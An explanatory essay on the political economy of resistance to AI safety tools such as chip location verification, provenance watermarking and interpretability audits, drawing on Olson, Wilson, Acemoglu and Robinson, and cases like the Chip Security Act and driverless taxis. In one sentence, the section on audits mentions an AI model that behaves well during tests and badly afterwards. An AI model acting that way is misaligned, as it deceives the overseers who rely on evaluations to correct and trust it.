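# How Incumbents Resist AI Safety Tools, and What Has Overcome Such Resistance

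## The tools, the groups they threaten, and why small groups often win

AI safety tools are technologies and procedures that reduce the harm an AI product can do, or that let outsiders check it. Some of them reduce an established group's sales, secrecy or freedom of action, and such a group may organize to keep them out. A current case is the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress that would require a way to check the location of exported AI chips, to stop smuggling to China. John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia, called such mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do these location checks, according to Newsroom America's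 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when *MIT Technology Review* asked it to confirm his account.

Even if Foster is right, the bill may still be a bad one. The association represents many firms, and a smaller maker may struggle with what Nvidia finds easy. We can't judge whether objections to a tool are true by looking at who stands to lose from it.

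### What the tools do

Location verification is a technical check that an AI chip is in or near the place where the rules allow it to be. A regulator could compare the result with the destination on the chip's export license.

Provenance watermarking adds a mark to AI-made content so that others can detect its origin. The mark is in the picture, recording or text itself, or in data attached to it. A newspaper could check a photograph for the mark before printing it.

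In an interpretability audit, outside auditors examine an AI model's internal workings as well as its answers. Auditors who see only the answers may miss a model that behaves well during tests and badly afterwards, and the internal workings give them a second source of evidence.

### Incumbents and what they defend

An incumbent is a firm, profession, union or public body that benefits from present arrangements and is organized enough to defend them. Often it is defending a rent, which is income above what a competitive or fully informed market would pay, and which it would lose if arrangements changed. For example, a chipmaker whose distributor quietly resells to smugglers would lose the income from those sales if everyone knew where the chips went. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, explains the industry's resistance in roughly this way, arguing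 that companies profit from every chip they sell, wherever it ends up. Because this is an opponent's account of the industry's motive, it is useful only as a guide to what to look for.

Blocking is organized action that prevents, delays or weakens the adoption of a tool. One way to block a tool is through regulatory capture, which means steering public rules toward the interests of the industry they govern and against the public interest. Capture can also produce a mandate, if an established firm persuades lawmakers to require a tool that only it can supply. An objection on the merits, such as that a tool is expensive, insecure or ineffective, is equally valid whoever raises it. Even a firm with a lot to lose can raise one. If a tracking feature would give hackers a way into a chip, that is a reason against the feature no matter who points it out.

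Incumbents need not be firms. A union may fight a device that would do its members' work, and a profession may resist a tool that replaces its members' judgment with a measurement. Governments can be incumbents too. Fortune (2025) reported that in the summer of 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over its H20 chips, claiming that the company had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable them. The regulators also referred to calls in Washington for tracking features. China had an obvious interest in chips that nobody abroad could trace or switch off. An advocacy group also becomes a kind of incumbent once its donations or standing depend on one remedy and somebody proposes a better one. Calling a group an incumbent is not a criticism, since some incumbents defend arrangements that are worth keeping.

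### Olson's logic of collective action

In his 1965 book *The Logic of Collective Action*, the American economist Mancur Olson challenged the then common assumption among economists that people with a common interest would act on it. A tariff raises the price of a crop for every farmer who grows it, including those who paid no dues to the organization that campaigned for the tariff. One farmer's dues will almost never decide the outcome, so each farmer does better to let the others pay. Olson concluded that unless a group is quite small, or some special device makes its members contribute, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests" (quoted in Ostrom).

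Suppose a campaign costs *c* and brings a group of *n* identical members a total benefit of *B*. A member who pays for the whole campaign gets back only *B/n*, and so has a reason to act alone only if *B/n* is greater than *c*. Each member's share is half in an industry of two equal firms, a tenth in a group of ten, and a millionth in a group of a million, as Olson (2008) explained in *Collective Action*. Small groups also have more reason to bargain. Each of two firms can see that its conduct changes the other's profits, so they have reason to negotiate the level of effort that is best for them jointly. In a group of a million, nobody notices whether one person contributes, so the members have nothing to bargain over.

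Suppose a safety tool would cost each of three chipmakers $100 million a year and be worth $2 a year to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $600 million a year and the chipmakers would lose $300 million, so the tool would be worth having. But a chipmaker that could block it with a $10 million campaign would save ten times that amount in the first year, while hardly anyone else would spend an afternoon campaigning for the tool to gain $2.

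Group members often differ in how much they have at stake. Olson also argued that the member with the most at stake may pay for much of the group's collective action alone, while smaller members benefit for free. He called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". In an industry with one dominant firm, that firm has the most reason to pay for lobbying, so the trade association's position may reflect the dominant firm's stake more than the average member's.

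Many unions and professional groups are powerful even though they have too many members for the small-group logic to apply. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which reward or penalize members according to whether they contribute. Many unions have made membership a condition of employment. Medical and legal associations offer journals, certification, referrals and insurance, and some farm organizations deduct dues from the rebates that members earn from farm cooperatives. Established groups can arrange such incentives far more easily than newcomers can, so a start-up with a new safety tool starts at a disadvantage, as does the public that the tool would protect.

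Not everyone accepts Olson's pessimism about large groups. The sociologist Oliver pointed out that Black Americans and women have built much larger movements in the United States than small constituencies such as Armenian Americans have. Larger groups have more resources and more people who might be willing to start organizing. In laboratory experiments, *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* found that groups of up to 100 people provided a shared good about as well as small groups did, even though each person's contribution made almost no difference. Those volunteers are very different, though, from a national public that has never heard of chip tracking. Both findings suggest that large groups can organize more often than Olson allowed, but neither gives any reason to think that three chipmakers would fail to organize.

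### Wilson's table

Safety rules pass over an industry's objection more often than Olson's logic alone would predict. James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, sorted proposed policies into four kinds of politics, based on whether the costs fall on a few or on many and whether the benefits go to a few or to many. The examples below come from Stanford's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a teaching sheet.

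| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organized sides fight and bargain (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics: someone must rouse the public against an organized opponent (closing loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries lobby quietly and few people notice (rivers and harbors projects) | Majoritarian politics: no small group has a special stake (welfare increases) |

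*Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (Gustavsson, 1980) reports that Wilson expected neither side to win permanently where both are organized. They reach something like a contract, then keep trying to renegotiate it by recruiting allies and going to court. Client politics favors low visibility, because publicity might prompt the people who bear the burden to object.

Most safety tools belong, at least at first, in the entrepreneurial cell of Wilson's table. Here a politician has much to gain by drawing attention to an evil, preferably one linked to a particular company, and little reason to compromise, since compromise would weaken the moral appeal. US car-safety laws passed this way in the 1960s, despite objections from well-organized business groups. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes entrepreneurial politics as an unexpectedly powerful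 force in American politics between 1966 and 1994, and Wilson's table as a counterweight to the cynical belief that special interests always win. But Wilson warned that the political fight shapes the remedy as much as any analysis of the problem does. A campaign can therefore defeat an industry and still produce a law that requires a poor tool.

Location verification fits the entrepreneurial cell best. A handful of chipmakers would bear most of the cost, and if the tool works, a very large number of people would each be a little more secure. The chipmakers are better organized, but they may still lose. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted that in December 2026 Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for a set of bills to further restrict chip sales to China.

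Provenance watermarking starts in the same cell, since AI developers bear the burden and everyone who looks at pictures or reads the news benefits. But news publishers and artists might gain enough from reliable marks to organize for them, which would move the dispute toward interest-group politics.

The politics of audits could shift even further. Only a few developers build the most advanced models, and audits would take up their staff's time and reduce their secrecy, while the public would benefit. But a law requiring developers to hire auditors would also create an auditing industry with a stake in the rule. And if the largest developers wrote a standard that smaller rivals could not afford to meet, audits would begin to look like client politics, with the large developers as the clients.

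These placements are judgments, and two criticisms of the table apply to them. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of a book that Wilson edited, repeats the legal scholar Peter Schuck's question about what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will fall. That is close to the normal situation for a new AI tool. Gustavsson asked what the costs should be measured against. Verification is a loss to a chipmaker compared with selling untracked chips, but it could be a gain compared with a ban on sales to any country where smuggling is likely, because it might keep that market open. The same firm could reasonably oppose verification in one year and ask for it in another if the likely alternative changed.

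Wilson did not expect the table to explain everything. He thought the theory that regulated industries get the rules they want was much too simple, and he also looked at the professional habits of an agency's staff and their fear of scandal. He distinguished the adoption of a new policy from its later amendment. A dramatic event or unusual leadership can get a new policy adopted, but the public argument then dies down, and amendments follow a different pattern. A group that lost the first vote may do better when the policy is amended.

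### Blocking, immaturity and unwilling customers

Many tools spread slowly even though nobody is blocking them. Some are not ready because they cost too much, fail too often, or have never run outside a laboratory, and buyers are sensible to wait. As a rough test, if a tool would still go unused after everyone stopped objecting to it, its problem is immaturity.

Historical data can separate the two causes on average. Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, followed 20 technologies in 23 countries over two centuries. They reasoned that lobbies have much more to defend when a new technology competes with a close predecessor, so political institutions that make it easier or harder to put up barriers should matter more in those cases. Each institutional measure they examined did have a significantly larger effect in those cases, and they concluded that lobbies are an important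 barrier to adoption. The result can't show which cause is at work in a particular dispute. It also applies imperfectly to safety tools, many of which threaten a firm's secrecy or sales rather than replace an older device.

The two explanations are hard to separate during a live dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association opposes the chip bill partly on the grounds that the technology is immature, yet independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed with Foster that the tracking technology was readily available. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund complains that trade associations want proof at the scale of global deployment before any mandate, but oppose the deployment that would supply it. A trial on a limited number of chips would provide evidence without global deployment, and a group's response to the offer of a trial is a better indication of which explanation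 applies than its press statements are.

The motive for a delay is especially hard to identify. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, noticed that the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 allows more time than the May 2025 version, and assumed that industry pressure was the cause. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, offers no evidence for this. The assumption may be correct, but an engineer with no stake in the matter might also have asked for more time.

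Customers who decline a tool are making a choice for themselves and don't stop anyone else from having it. The chip association relies partly on such choices when it warns that a mandate could undermine global trust in American chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a similar worry about controls that come too early. If buyers can turn to another country's chips, the worry is an objection on the merits, since a tracker does no good in a chip that nobody buys. But it matters who objects, because a smuggler's front company will also refuse location verification, and its refusal counts in the tool's favor. When a government summons the seller, as China's did, the refusal has become organized action and counts as blocking.

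Anyone judging a dispute over a safety tool should predict who will resist, and how hard, before hearing the arguments, because the prediction shows which claims need the closest checking. They should then test the objections. A sound objection is a reason to repair or drop the tool, and no tactic will answer it. If the tool survives, they can choose how to overcome the resistance, whether through a binding standard, a change in who pays for failures, a new ally, or a bargain with the group that stands to lose. Once the tool is adopted, they should check that it does what it was meant to do.

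## Working out who will resist, and how hard

The first step in predicting resistance to a safety tool is to list the groups it would affect and what each would lose. The list should cover suppliers, workers, professions and public bodies as well as the firms that make the product. Press statements are a poor guide at this stage because a group that expects to lose money has good reason to talk about something else.

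### Three kinds of loss

Some tools displace sales because buyers use them instead of an existing product or worker. Driverless taxis, for example, take fares from human drivers. Displacement is the easiest loss for outsiders to estimate because prices, wages and sales are often public.

Other tools expose facts. An audit may reveal that an AI model has a dangerous ability, and the developer may then face lawsuits, cancelled contracts or new rules. An outsider can't easily estimate this loss, because its size depends on facts that are still hidden. A firm with little to hide has less reason to resist, so fierce resistance is some evidence of a problem. The evidence is weak, because an honest firm may also resist for fear that an auditor will leak its trade secrets.

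A tool can also make a rule enforceable by letting others check compliance. People who had been breaking the rule at little risk then lose the profit from doing so. They will rarely admit this in public and will probably argue about cost, privacy or reliability instead, though those arguments may still be correct.

One tool can impose different losses on different groups. An electronic logbook for trucks takes sales from the printers of paper logbooks. It shows investigators how long a driver had been driving before a crash, which can expose the trucking company to liability. It also lets regulators enforce the legal limit on driving hours against drivers who used to exceed it. The printers, companies and drivers may all oppose the logbook, but an offer that satisfies one group won't satisfy the others.

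### What resistance is worth

The next step is to compare a group's expected gain from resisting with the cost. Let *L* be the loss the group avoids if the tool is defeated, *d* the amount by which a campaign raises the chance that the tool is defeated, and *c* the cost of the campaign. Resisting is worthwhile for the group if *d* × *L* is greater than *c*.

In an invented example, five equal firms would together lose $2 billion if a tool became compulsory, and a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating the requirement from 30% to 50%. The expected gain is 20% of $2 billion, or $400 million, eight times the cost of the campaign. Even a firm that paid for the whole campaign would come out ahead, because its own share of the expected gain is $80 million. So the temptation to let others pay, which Olson saw as the weakness of large groups, would not stop these five firms from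 campaigning.

Now suppose the tool would be worth $30 to each of 100 million people. The public would gain $3 billion, $1 billion more than the firms would lose. A $50 million counter-campaign that cancelled out the firms' 20 points would be worth $600 million to the public, but only $6 to each person, so no individual would fund it.

The firms may resist even if they are unlikely to win, because their campaign pays for itself if it raises their chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. Even if the tool is certain to win eventually, the campaign may pay for itself through delay. If the $2 billion loss is spread evenly over the ten years in which the firms expect to sell the product, each year of delay saves them $200 million.

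In a real dispute, *d* is a guess, so it helps to try a low and a high value and trust the prediction only if both give the same answer. With $2 billion at stake, almost any plausible value predicts a fight. A group that stood to lose $100 million would need the same campaign to shift the odds by more than 50 percentage points, so it would probably choose something cheaper. A letter to the regulator costs very little, so nearly everyone with something to lose will object in some form. The calculation mainly helps predict who will spend heavily. Along with the money spent on a campaign, the calculation should count harm to the group's reputation and the risk of provoking a harsher rule.

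### Losing money and losing power

A new technology can change who has political influence, which the calculation so far treats as fixed. A group may care more about its influence than its income. In *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, the economists Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) question the usual view that groups block technologies to protect their income. They ask why a group strong enough to block a technology doesn't let it in and tax the gains. They also note that many groups that lost income failed to stop the change, including the Luddites, the English weavers who fought mechanization.

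Their model has a monopolist that also controls the government, and a rival with a better technology. The monopolist can pay a cost *C* to keep the rival out, and it then goes on earning its old profit, *P*. Or it can let the rival in, give up that profit, and collect tax revenue *R* from the rival for as long as it holds power. Power also brings it other income, *T*. It keeps power with probability *q* if it blocks the rival and *s* if it doesn't, where *s* is no higher than *q*. Blocking pays if

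(*q* − *s*)*T* + *P* − *sR* > *C*.

The first term is the income from power that the monopolist would put at risk by letting the rival in. In an invented example, *T* is 100, *P* is 40, *R* is 60 and *C* is 10. If the monopolist is sure to keep power either way, *q* and *s* are both 1 and the left side is −20, so it does better to admit the rival and tax it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, it is an economic loser, because it loses its old business, but not a political loser. If instead it would keep power with probability 0.9 if it blocked and 0.5 if it didn't, the left side rises to 50, which is above the cost of 10, so it blocks. A group with no power can't block anything, however much it loses, so the groups to watch are those that have power and would lose it through the change.

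Acemoglu and Robinson used this to interpret the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, while the Russian empire had 501 km and the Habsburg empire 1,357 km. Landowners stood to lose from industrialization in all four places. Those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power and did not try to stop industrialization, but those in the Russian and Habsburg empires opposed it because they feared revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson called this explanation speculative, and four cases can't rule out other causes.

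In a later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), they asked how blocking depends on political competition. A ruler decides whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by *a*, and the citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler. The ruler starts with some advantage over challengers, *m*, which is small where competition is fierce. Adopting the technology causes upheaval, so a ruler who blocks it has a larger advantage, *g* × *m*, with *g* at least 1. But citizens also know that a challenger would bring the technology in, which counts against a ruler who blocks it. In the 2002 draft, Acemoglu and Robinson derived these chances of staying in power:

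- a ruler who adopts: ½ + *m*
- a ruler who blocks: ½ + *gm* − (*a* − 1)

Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. The ruler adopts if *a* times the first chance is at least as large as the second. The table shows the results for invented values of *a* = 1.1 and *g* = 3. A value of 1 means holding power for certain with the old technology.

| Ruler's advantage (*m*) | Chance of survival if adopting | Chance of survival if blocking | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
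|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fierce competition) | 50% | 40% | 0.55 | 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.2 (limited competition) | 70% | 100% | 0.77 | 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 (secure) | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.00 | Adopt |

A ruler facing fierce competition adopts a new technology because citizens would otherwise look for a ruler who will. A fully secure ruler also adopts it, because it brings in extra revenue without threatening their hold on power. Rulers are most likely to block the technology when they are fairly safe but might lose power if it were adopted. They also become more likely to block it as their other income from holding power grows.

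Outside threats, by contrast, make rulers more willing to adopt new technology. Acemoglu and Robinson added to their model a foreign power that is more likely to invade successfully if the country falls behind, so blocking technology puts the ruler at risk from abroad. They pointed to Russia, whose rulers dropped their opposition to industry after losing the Crimean War, and to Japan, which industrialized quickly under pressure from Western powers.

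The model describes rulers, so it applies to firms and unions facing safety tools only by analogy. Still, it suggests asking whether a tool would weaken each group's influence over later decisions. A developer that is the only source of information about its own models has a lot of influence when lawmakers write rules about them, and an outside auditor would weaken that influence even if the audit found nothing wrong. The model also suggests that a firm with a comfortable lead that the tool could undo deserves closer attention than a struggling firm that needs something new to offer its customers. Resistance may soften if a foreign competitor starts selling a safer product, or if the likely alternative to the tool is a ban.

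### How much blocking slows a technology

Comin and Hobijn found that political institutions matter more to a new technology when it has a close predecessor. Their study also gives some idea of how much lobbying slows adoption. They could not measure lobbying directly, so they relied on how much better each technology was than the one before it. A regulation can tip buyers back toward an old product if the new one is only somewhat better, but lobbying against a vastly better product is a waste of money.

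Comin and Hobijn classed telephones, cars and steamships as technologies with a close predecessor. The technologies without one included Bessemer steel, which raised output per hour about half a million times, and the telegraph, which cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes. The researchers then compared countries on how democratic they were, whether the military ruled, how well the courts worked and how freely the legislature could act. They allowed for income, schooling, electricity production and each technology's usual pace.

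Democracy and effective courts helped technologies with a close predecessor more than those without one, and military rule hurt them more. A legislature that could act freely also slowed them more, although people usually consider a strong legislature a good institution. In a 2006 draft, Comin and Hobijn estimated that lobbies accounted for about half the observed variation in how far such technologies had spread. The result for courts lost statistical significance in several stricter tests. When Comin and Hobijn controlled for all lasting differences between countries, the estimates for democracy and military rule fell by about half, while the result for legislatures held up.

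In China, for example, rivers and canals already carried coal, so railways were useful but not revolutionary for freight. Boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping the rice tax by canal, lobbied against railways, and opponents refused permits and even blew up bridges. By the end of the 19th century, China had 829 km of track. Spain, which had almost no navigable rivers and was also undemocratic for part of the period, had 13 times as much, though it is far smaller.

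The estimate that lobbies account for about half the variation does not apply to the many AI safety tools that replace no earlier product. Comin and Hobijn would expect such a tool to spread quickly under any political system, because nobody has sales to defend. But a tool that exposes facts or makes conduct enforceable creates losers even if it replaces nothing, and the study did not test how hard such losers fight. The study also has little evidence on conflicts over jobs, since industrial robots were the only labor-saving technology in the data.

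Their model does help estimate one part of the expected-gain calculation, the cost of a campaign, *c*. To win a favor, a lobby must compensate legislators for the risk of losing office and the trouble of getting around courts and other checks. Where voters and courts are watching closely, *c* is higher, and a group facing a given loss is less likely to fight. Lobbying in the model also only delays the new technology, which is one more reason to count the value of delay.

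### When an incumbent wants the rule

Listing the firms that would lose money under a safety rule can misidentify opponents, because a firm may gain from a rule that costs its rivals more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, pointed out that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Raising rivals' costs is often a better strategy than cutting prices to drive them out, because it can be profitable at once, even if no rival leaves the market, while a price cut loses money now in the hope of profits later.

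The strategy is profitable if the rule raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a rule adds $2 to the dominant firm's cost per unit and $10 to its small rivals' cost. The rivals cut production, and the market price rises by $6. The dominant firm then earns $4 more on every unit and can also sell more units. The gain is larger if customers have few alternatives, because they keep buying at the higher price.

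Fixed costs can deter start-ups from entering a market, because small firms spread them over fewer units. A $5 million safety test adds 50 cents to each unit for a firm that sells ten million, and $50 for one that sells a hundred thousand.

The appliance maker Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter efficiency rules (Puller 2006, *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*). The oil company Unocal went further. In 1991 it showed California's air regulator that refiners could make cleaner gasoline fairly cheaply, but didn't mention that it had applied for a patent. The regulator adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later ruled that Unocal could collect 5.75 cents a gallon from refiners who infringed it.

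Unocal influenced the standard through the research it chose to present and what it left out. *For Safety or Profit?* (2019), a study of health and safety standards, formally models when firms will seek stricter standards on their own products and describes how they use scientific information to get them. Neither an incumbent's support for a tool nor its opposition therefore proves much about the tool's merits. Unocal's research may well have given California's drivers cleaner air, even though its rivals paid for it.

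The list needs a separate entry for each firm, showing how its costs compare with its rivals'. If a tool would cost some firms much more than others, the industry is likely to split, and the firms with low costs may support the tool.

### Keeping an advance quiet

A firm may also conceal that a tool is possible. Regulators often set a standard before anyone knows how to meet it cheaply, and revise it once they see what the industry can do. In 1990 California required carmakers to sell vehicles with no exhaust emissions, then rolled the schedule back several times because few such vehicles were commercially feasible. A firm that announces a cheap solution can expect a stricter standard, so it may keep quiet in the hope of a looser one.

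Economists already knew of this problem when Puller modeled it. In the model, a regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much to spend on research, and the regulator then revises the standard based on what they found. In one numerical example with a single firm, the firm did no research, and regulation delivered 83% of the possible benefit to society, compared with 98% when the regulator could commit to the original standard.

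Puller's own contribution was to show that competition has the opposite effect. With two competing firms, each had a reason to innovate, since a stricter standard would hurt whichever one had fallen behind. Regulation then delivered 99% of the possible benefit, even though the regulator couldn't commit to a standard in advance. But this incentive weakened when the firms could copy each other. Once 80% of one firm's improvement leaked to the other, neither did any research. Puller warned that the results depend on the numbers and functional forms chosen, so they show the direction of the incentives but not their strength in any real industry.

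The model concerns firms that do too little research, but the same incentive applies to a firm deciding whether to reveal a safety advance it has already found. The incentive is strongest for a firm without close rivals, or for rivals that have agreed to hold back. When such a firm says that a tool is infeasible, it is worth checking its patents, job advertisements and the features it sells to favored customers.

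### Paying the losers

If a tool is worth more to the public than it costs the losers, the public could pay the losers enough to leave both sides better off. In the earlier example, the public gains $3 billion and the firms lose $2 billion, so a payment of $2.5 billion to the firms should end the dispute. Such deals are rare, partly because the losers can't be sure of being paid. Once they stop resisting and the tool is in place, the other side has little reason to keep its promise to pay.

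Economists call the optimistic view a political Coase theorem, after Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient outcome. In the 2003 article *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu argued that it fails because no higher authority can hold whoever controls the state to a contract about how they will use their power later. The problem is worst for people who would lose political power, since the change itself takes away the power they would need to collect any promised compensation.

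In *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014) tested in a laboratory how players' ability to commit affected their combined earnings. Only large improvements in that ability made a significant difference. But when commitment was weak, players cooperated more than the theory predicted, so an unenforceable promise is not always worthless. The players had far less at stake than people whose jobs depend on the outcome.

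Driverless taxis are a good test of these ideas because the possible safety gain is large and the losers are easy to identify. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Paid drivers would lose fares to these cars and get almost nothing in return. In Boston in 2025, the Teamsters union backed a proposal to require a human safety operator in every driverless vehicle. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow driverless taxi services outside New York City, then withdrew the plan in February for lack of support in the legislature.

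Suppose, again with invented numbers, that driverless taxis would be worth $500 million a year to a city and would cost 10,000 drivers $30,000 a year each, or $300 million in all. The city could pay every driver $40,000 a year and still be $100 million ahead. The drivers' union might have reason to refuse even so, because it would lose its power to enforce the deal. Today it can strike and leave people without taxis. Five years later, most of its members and their dues would be gone, and a strike would inconvenience nobody. If the city then ran short of money, it could easily cut the payments.

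Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) distinguishes the power that laws give a group from the power it draws from its resources and organization. Drivers have mostly the second kind, and driverless taxis would erode it. Drivers could then struggle to hold the city to its offer, so the union's resistance would be rational even if the offer is generous and sincere. The same concern helps explain the demand for a human operator. That rule keeps drivers employed, and anyone can check whether the company is complying by looking into the car, but it also removes most of the savings that could have funded a better deal for drivers.

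A more credible offer would pay the drivers before they give up their leverage. A city could require companies to pay a lump sum into a fund that the drivers' own trustees control, and issue operating permits only once the money is there. It could also let in a limited number of vehicles at a time, so that the union keeps some ability to strike until the last payment arrives. Both would cost more upfront than a promise of retraining, and the city would have to guard against exaggerated claims of loss.

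Compensation suits displaced sales better than the other kinds of loss. A taxi driver did nothing wrong by earning a living from work that a machine can now do more safely. But paying a firm for the income it loses when an audit exposes a defect would reward it for having hidden the defect, and it would make no sense to pay a smuggler to accept location verification.

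## Telling a self-interested objection from a sound one

A firm that would lose $2 billion if lawmakers required a tool will probably call the tool infeasible whether it is or not. Suppose there is a 95% chance the firm would say this if the tool were infeasible, and a 90% chance if it were feasible. Someone who thought the tool was 50% likely to be infeasible should raise that to only 51% after hearing the firm. The firm's statement is very weak evidence that the tool is infeasible, but it isn't evidence that the tool is feasible.

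To learn more, one has to look for facts that would be different if the objection were false, or at least if the objector didn't believe it. Those are separate tests, because a lobbyist may raise a doubt in bad faith and still be correct.

### Five tests

A firm's internal memos, test results and patents can contradict what it tells lawmakers, as tobacco firms' papers eventually did. A clear contradiction is strong evidence of bad faith, because the people who wrote the memos didn't expect outsiders to read them. A match shows only that the firm believes its objection, which may still be wrong. Internal records also tend to come out late, through lawsuits or leaks, and whoever releases them chooses which ones the public sees. A recollection of a private conversation, like Congressman Foster's account of what Nvidia told him, is weaker evidence than a document.

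A company's conduct is easier to observe than its motives. If it already uses or sells the thing it calls infeasible, it should explain the difference, and there may be a good explanation. For example, a hotel chain that tracks its own laptops has shown that tracking works when the owner cooperates, but not that it works when the owner wants to hide the machine.

Lawmakers can test an objection by amending the proposal to meet it. Suppose an AI developer says that an audit would leak its trade secrets, and lawmakers amend the bill to require auditors to work on the developer's premises and take nothing away. If the developer drops its opposition, the amendment has improved the bill. If it starts to complain about cost, which it had never mentioned, trade secrets were probably not its main concern. A group can honestly hold several objections at once, so it helps to ask for all of them at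 the start. Someone who objects on principle may also sincerely reject every amendment.

Another test is whether people with no stake share the objection. Agreement from independent engineers is strong support if it rests on their own measurements, but weak support if they are repeating the manufacturer's figures. A broad coalition can look like independent agreement, and it can influence officials. Maraam Dwidar, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, found that agencies respond most to comments from coalitions of diverse organizations. It helps to check whether the members of such a coalition would all lose money from the same rule.

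The last test is what evidence the objector offers. An objector who reports a failure rate and how it was measured lets others repeat the measurement, which they can't do with a bare warning that a tool is "untested". But the amount of evidence is a poor guide to whether the objection is true, because a rich industry can pay for studies and a small firm with a correct objection may have no data.

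### What commenters on AI policy cite

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and consider them before deciding. Because the comments are mostly public, researchers can see what evidence each group puts forward. One worry is "information capture", in which firms gain an advantage by submitting so much technical material that no one else can match it.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in US AI policy. The researchers collected 40 dockets, which are agencies' files on a proposed rule or a request for information, from ten federal agencies. They discarded very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments. A language model picked out the citations, and the researchers sorted the cited sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and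 websites. Longer comments contain more citations, so they compared groups at equal comment length. The table shows how many citations each group made for every citation by a business.

| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | 8.2 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Government | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | no clear difference |
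| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | no clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Businesses cited mostly websites, and their comments contained less technical literature than other people's, the opposite of what we would expect if they were overwhelming regulators with it. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that firms capture AI policy through comments alone. They had also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than others did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 38 organizations that accounted for 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

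The word "alone" matters because firms also lobby, testify to Congress and talk to the press. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed anything, since many of the proposals have not led to a regulation. Counting citations also misses some technical information. A chipmaker that describes its own test results without a footnote gives the regulator valuable information, but its comment would be counted as having no citations.

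Earlier studies found that business influences rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, and their influence grew as the business share of comments rose. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 regulations that went through White House review, a later and less public stage. Rules were more likely to change there when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. But in a 2026 study described by Tran and colleagues, Love found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite a comment to show a court that they considered it.

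Firms that cite few sources may still persuade officials through sheer numbers, unpublished data or the threat of a lawsuit. The older studies also covered few or no AI rules, so the pattern may not hold for AI.

The kind of evidence behind an objection can matter more than the quantity. Hemmerich and colleagues (2017) studied comments on tobacco rules proposed by the US Food and Drug Administration. Opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer-reviewed or whose authors had a conflict of interest. That is a reason to check opponents' sources first, but it doesn't make any particular claim of theirs false.

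A rule that suits an industry doesn't prove that the industry captured the regulator, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued in 2013. A regulator that refuses to require an unreliable device is right to do so, even though the refusal will please the manufacturers. Someone who alleges capture should be able to show that a different rule would have served the public better and that industry pressure prevented it.

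### A hard case: cars that detect drunk drivers

In November 2021 Congress ordered the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require drunk-driver detection in new cars. The system must work passively, without any action by the driver. It can measure blood alcohol or infer impairment from how the person drives, and it must then prevent or limit the car's operation. The law set a deadline of November 2024 and allowed up to three more years if the technology could not meet the usual legal requirements for a safety standard. NHTSA asked for comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. According to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), the agency had issued no regulation as of late October 2026.

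Drunk-driving crashes killed 11,904 people in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that the law would save more than 10,000 lives a year once it is fully in effect. The source for that estimate is Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026), which campaigned for the law.

The objectors have little in common. Carmakers would have to pay for the equipment and deal with customers whose cars wouldn't start. Bars and restaurants would sell less if people feared that a glass of wine with dinner might leave them stranded. Privacy advocates dislike a device that watches the driver, critics in Congress call it a "kill switch", and many engineers doubt that it can be accurate enough.

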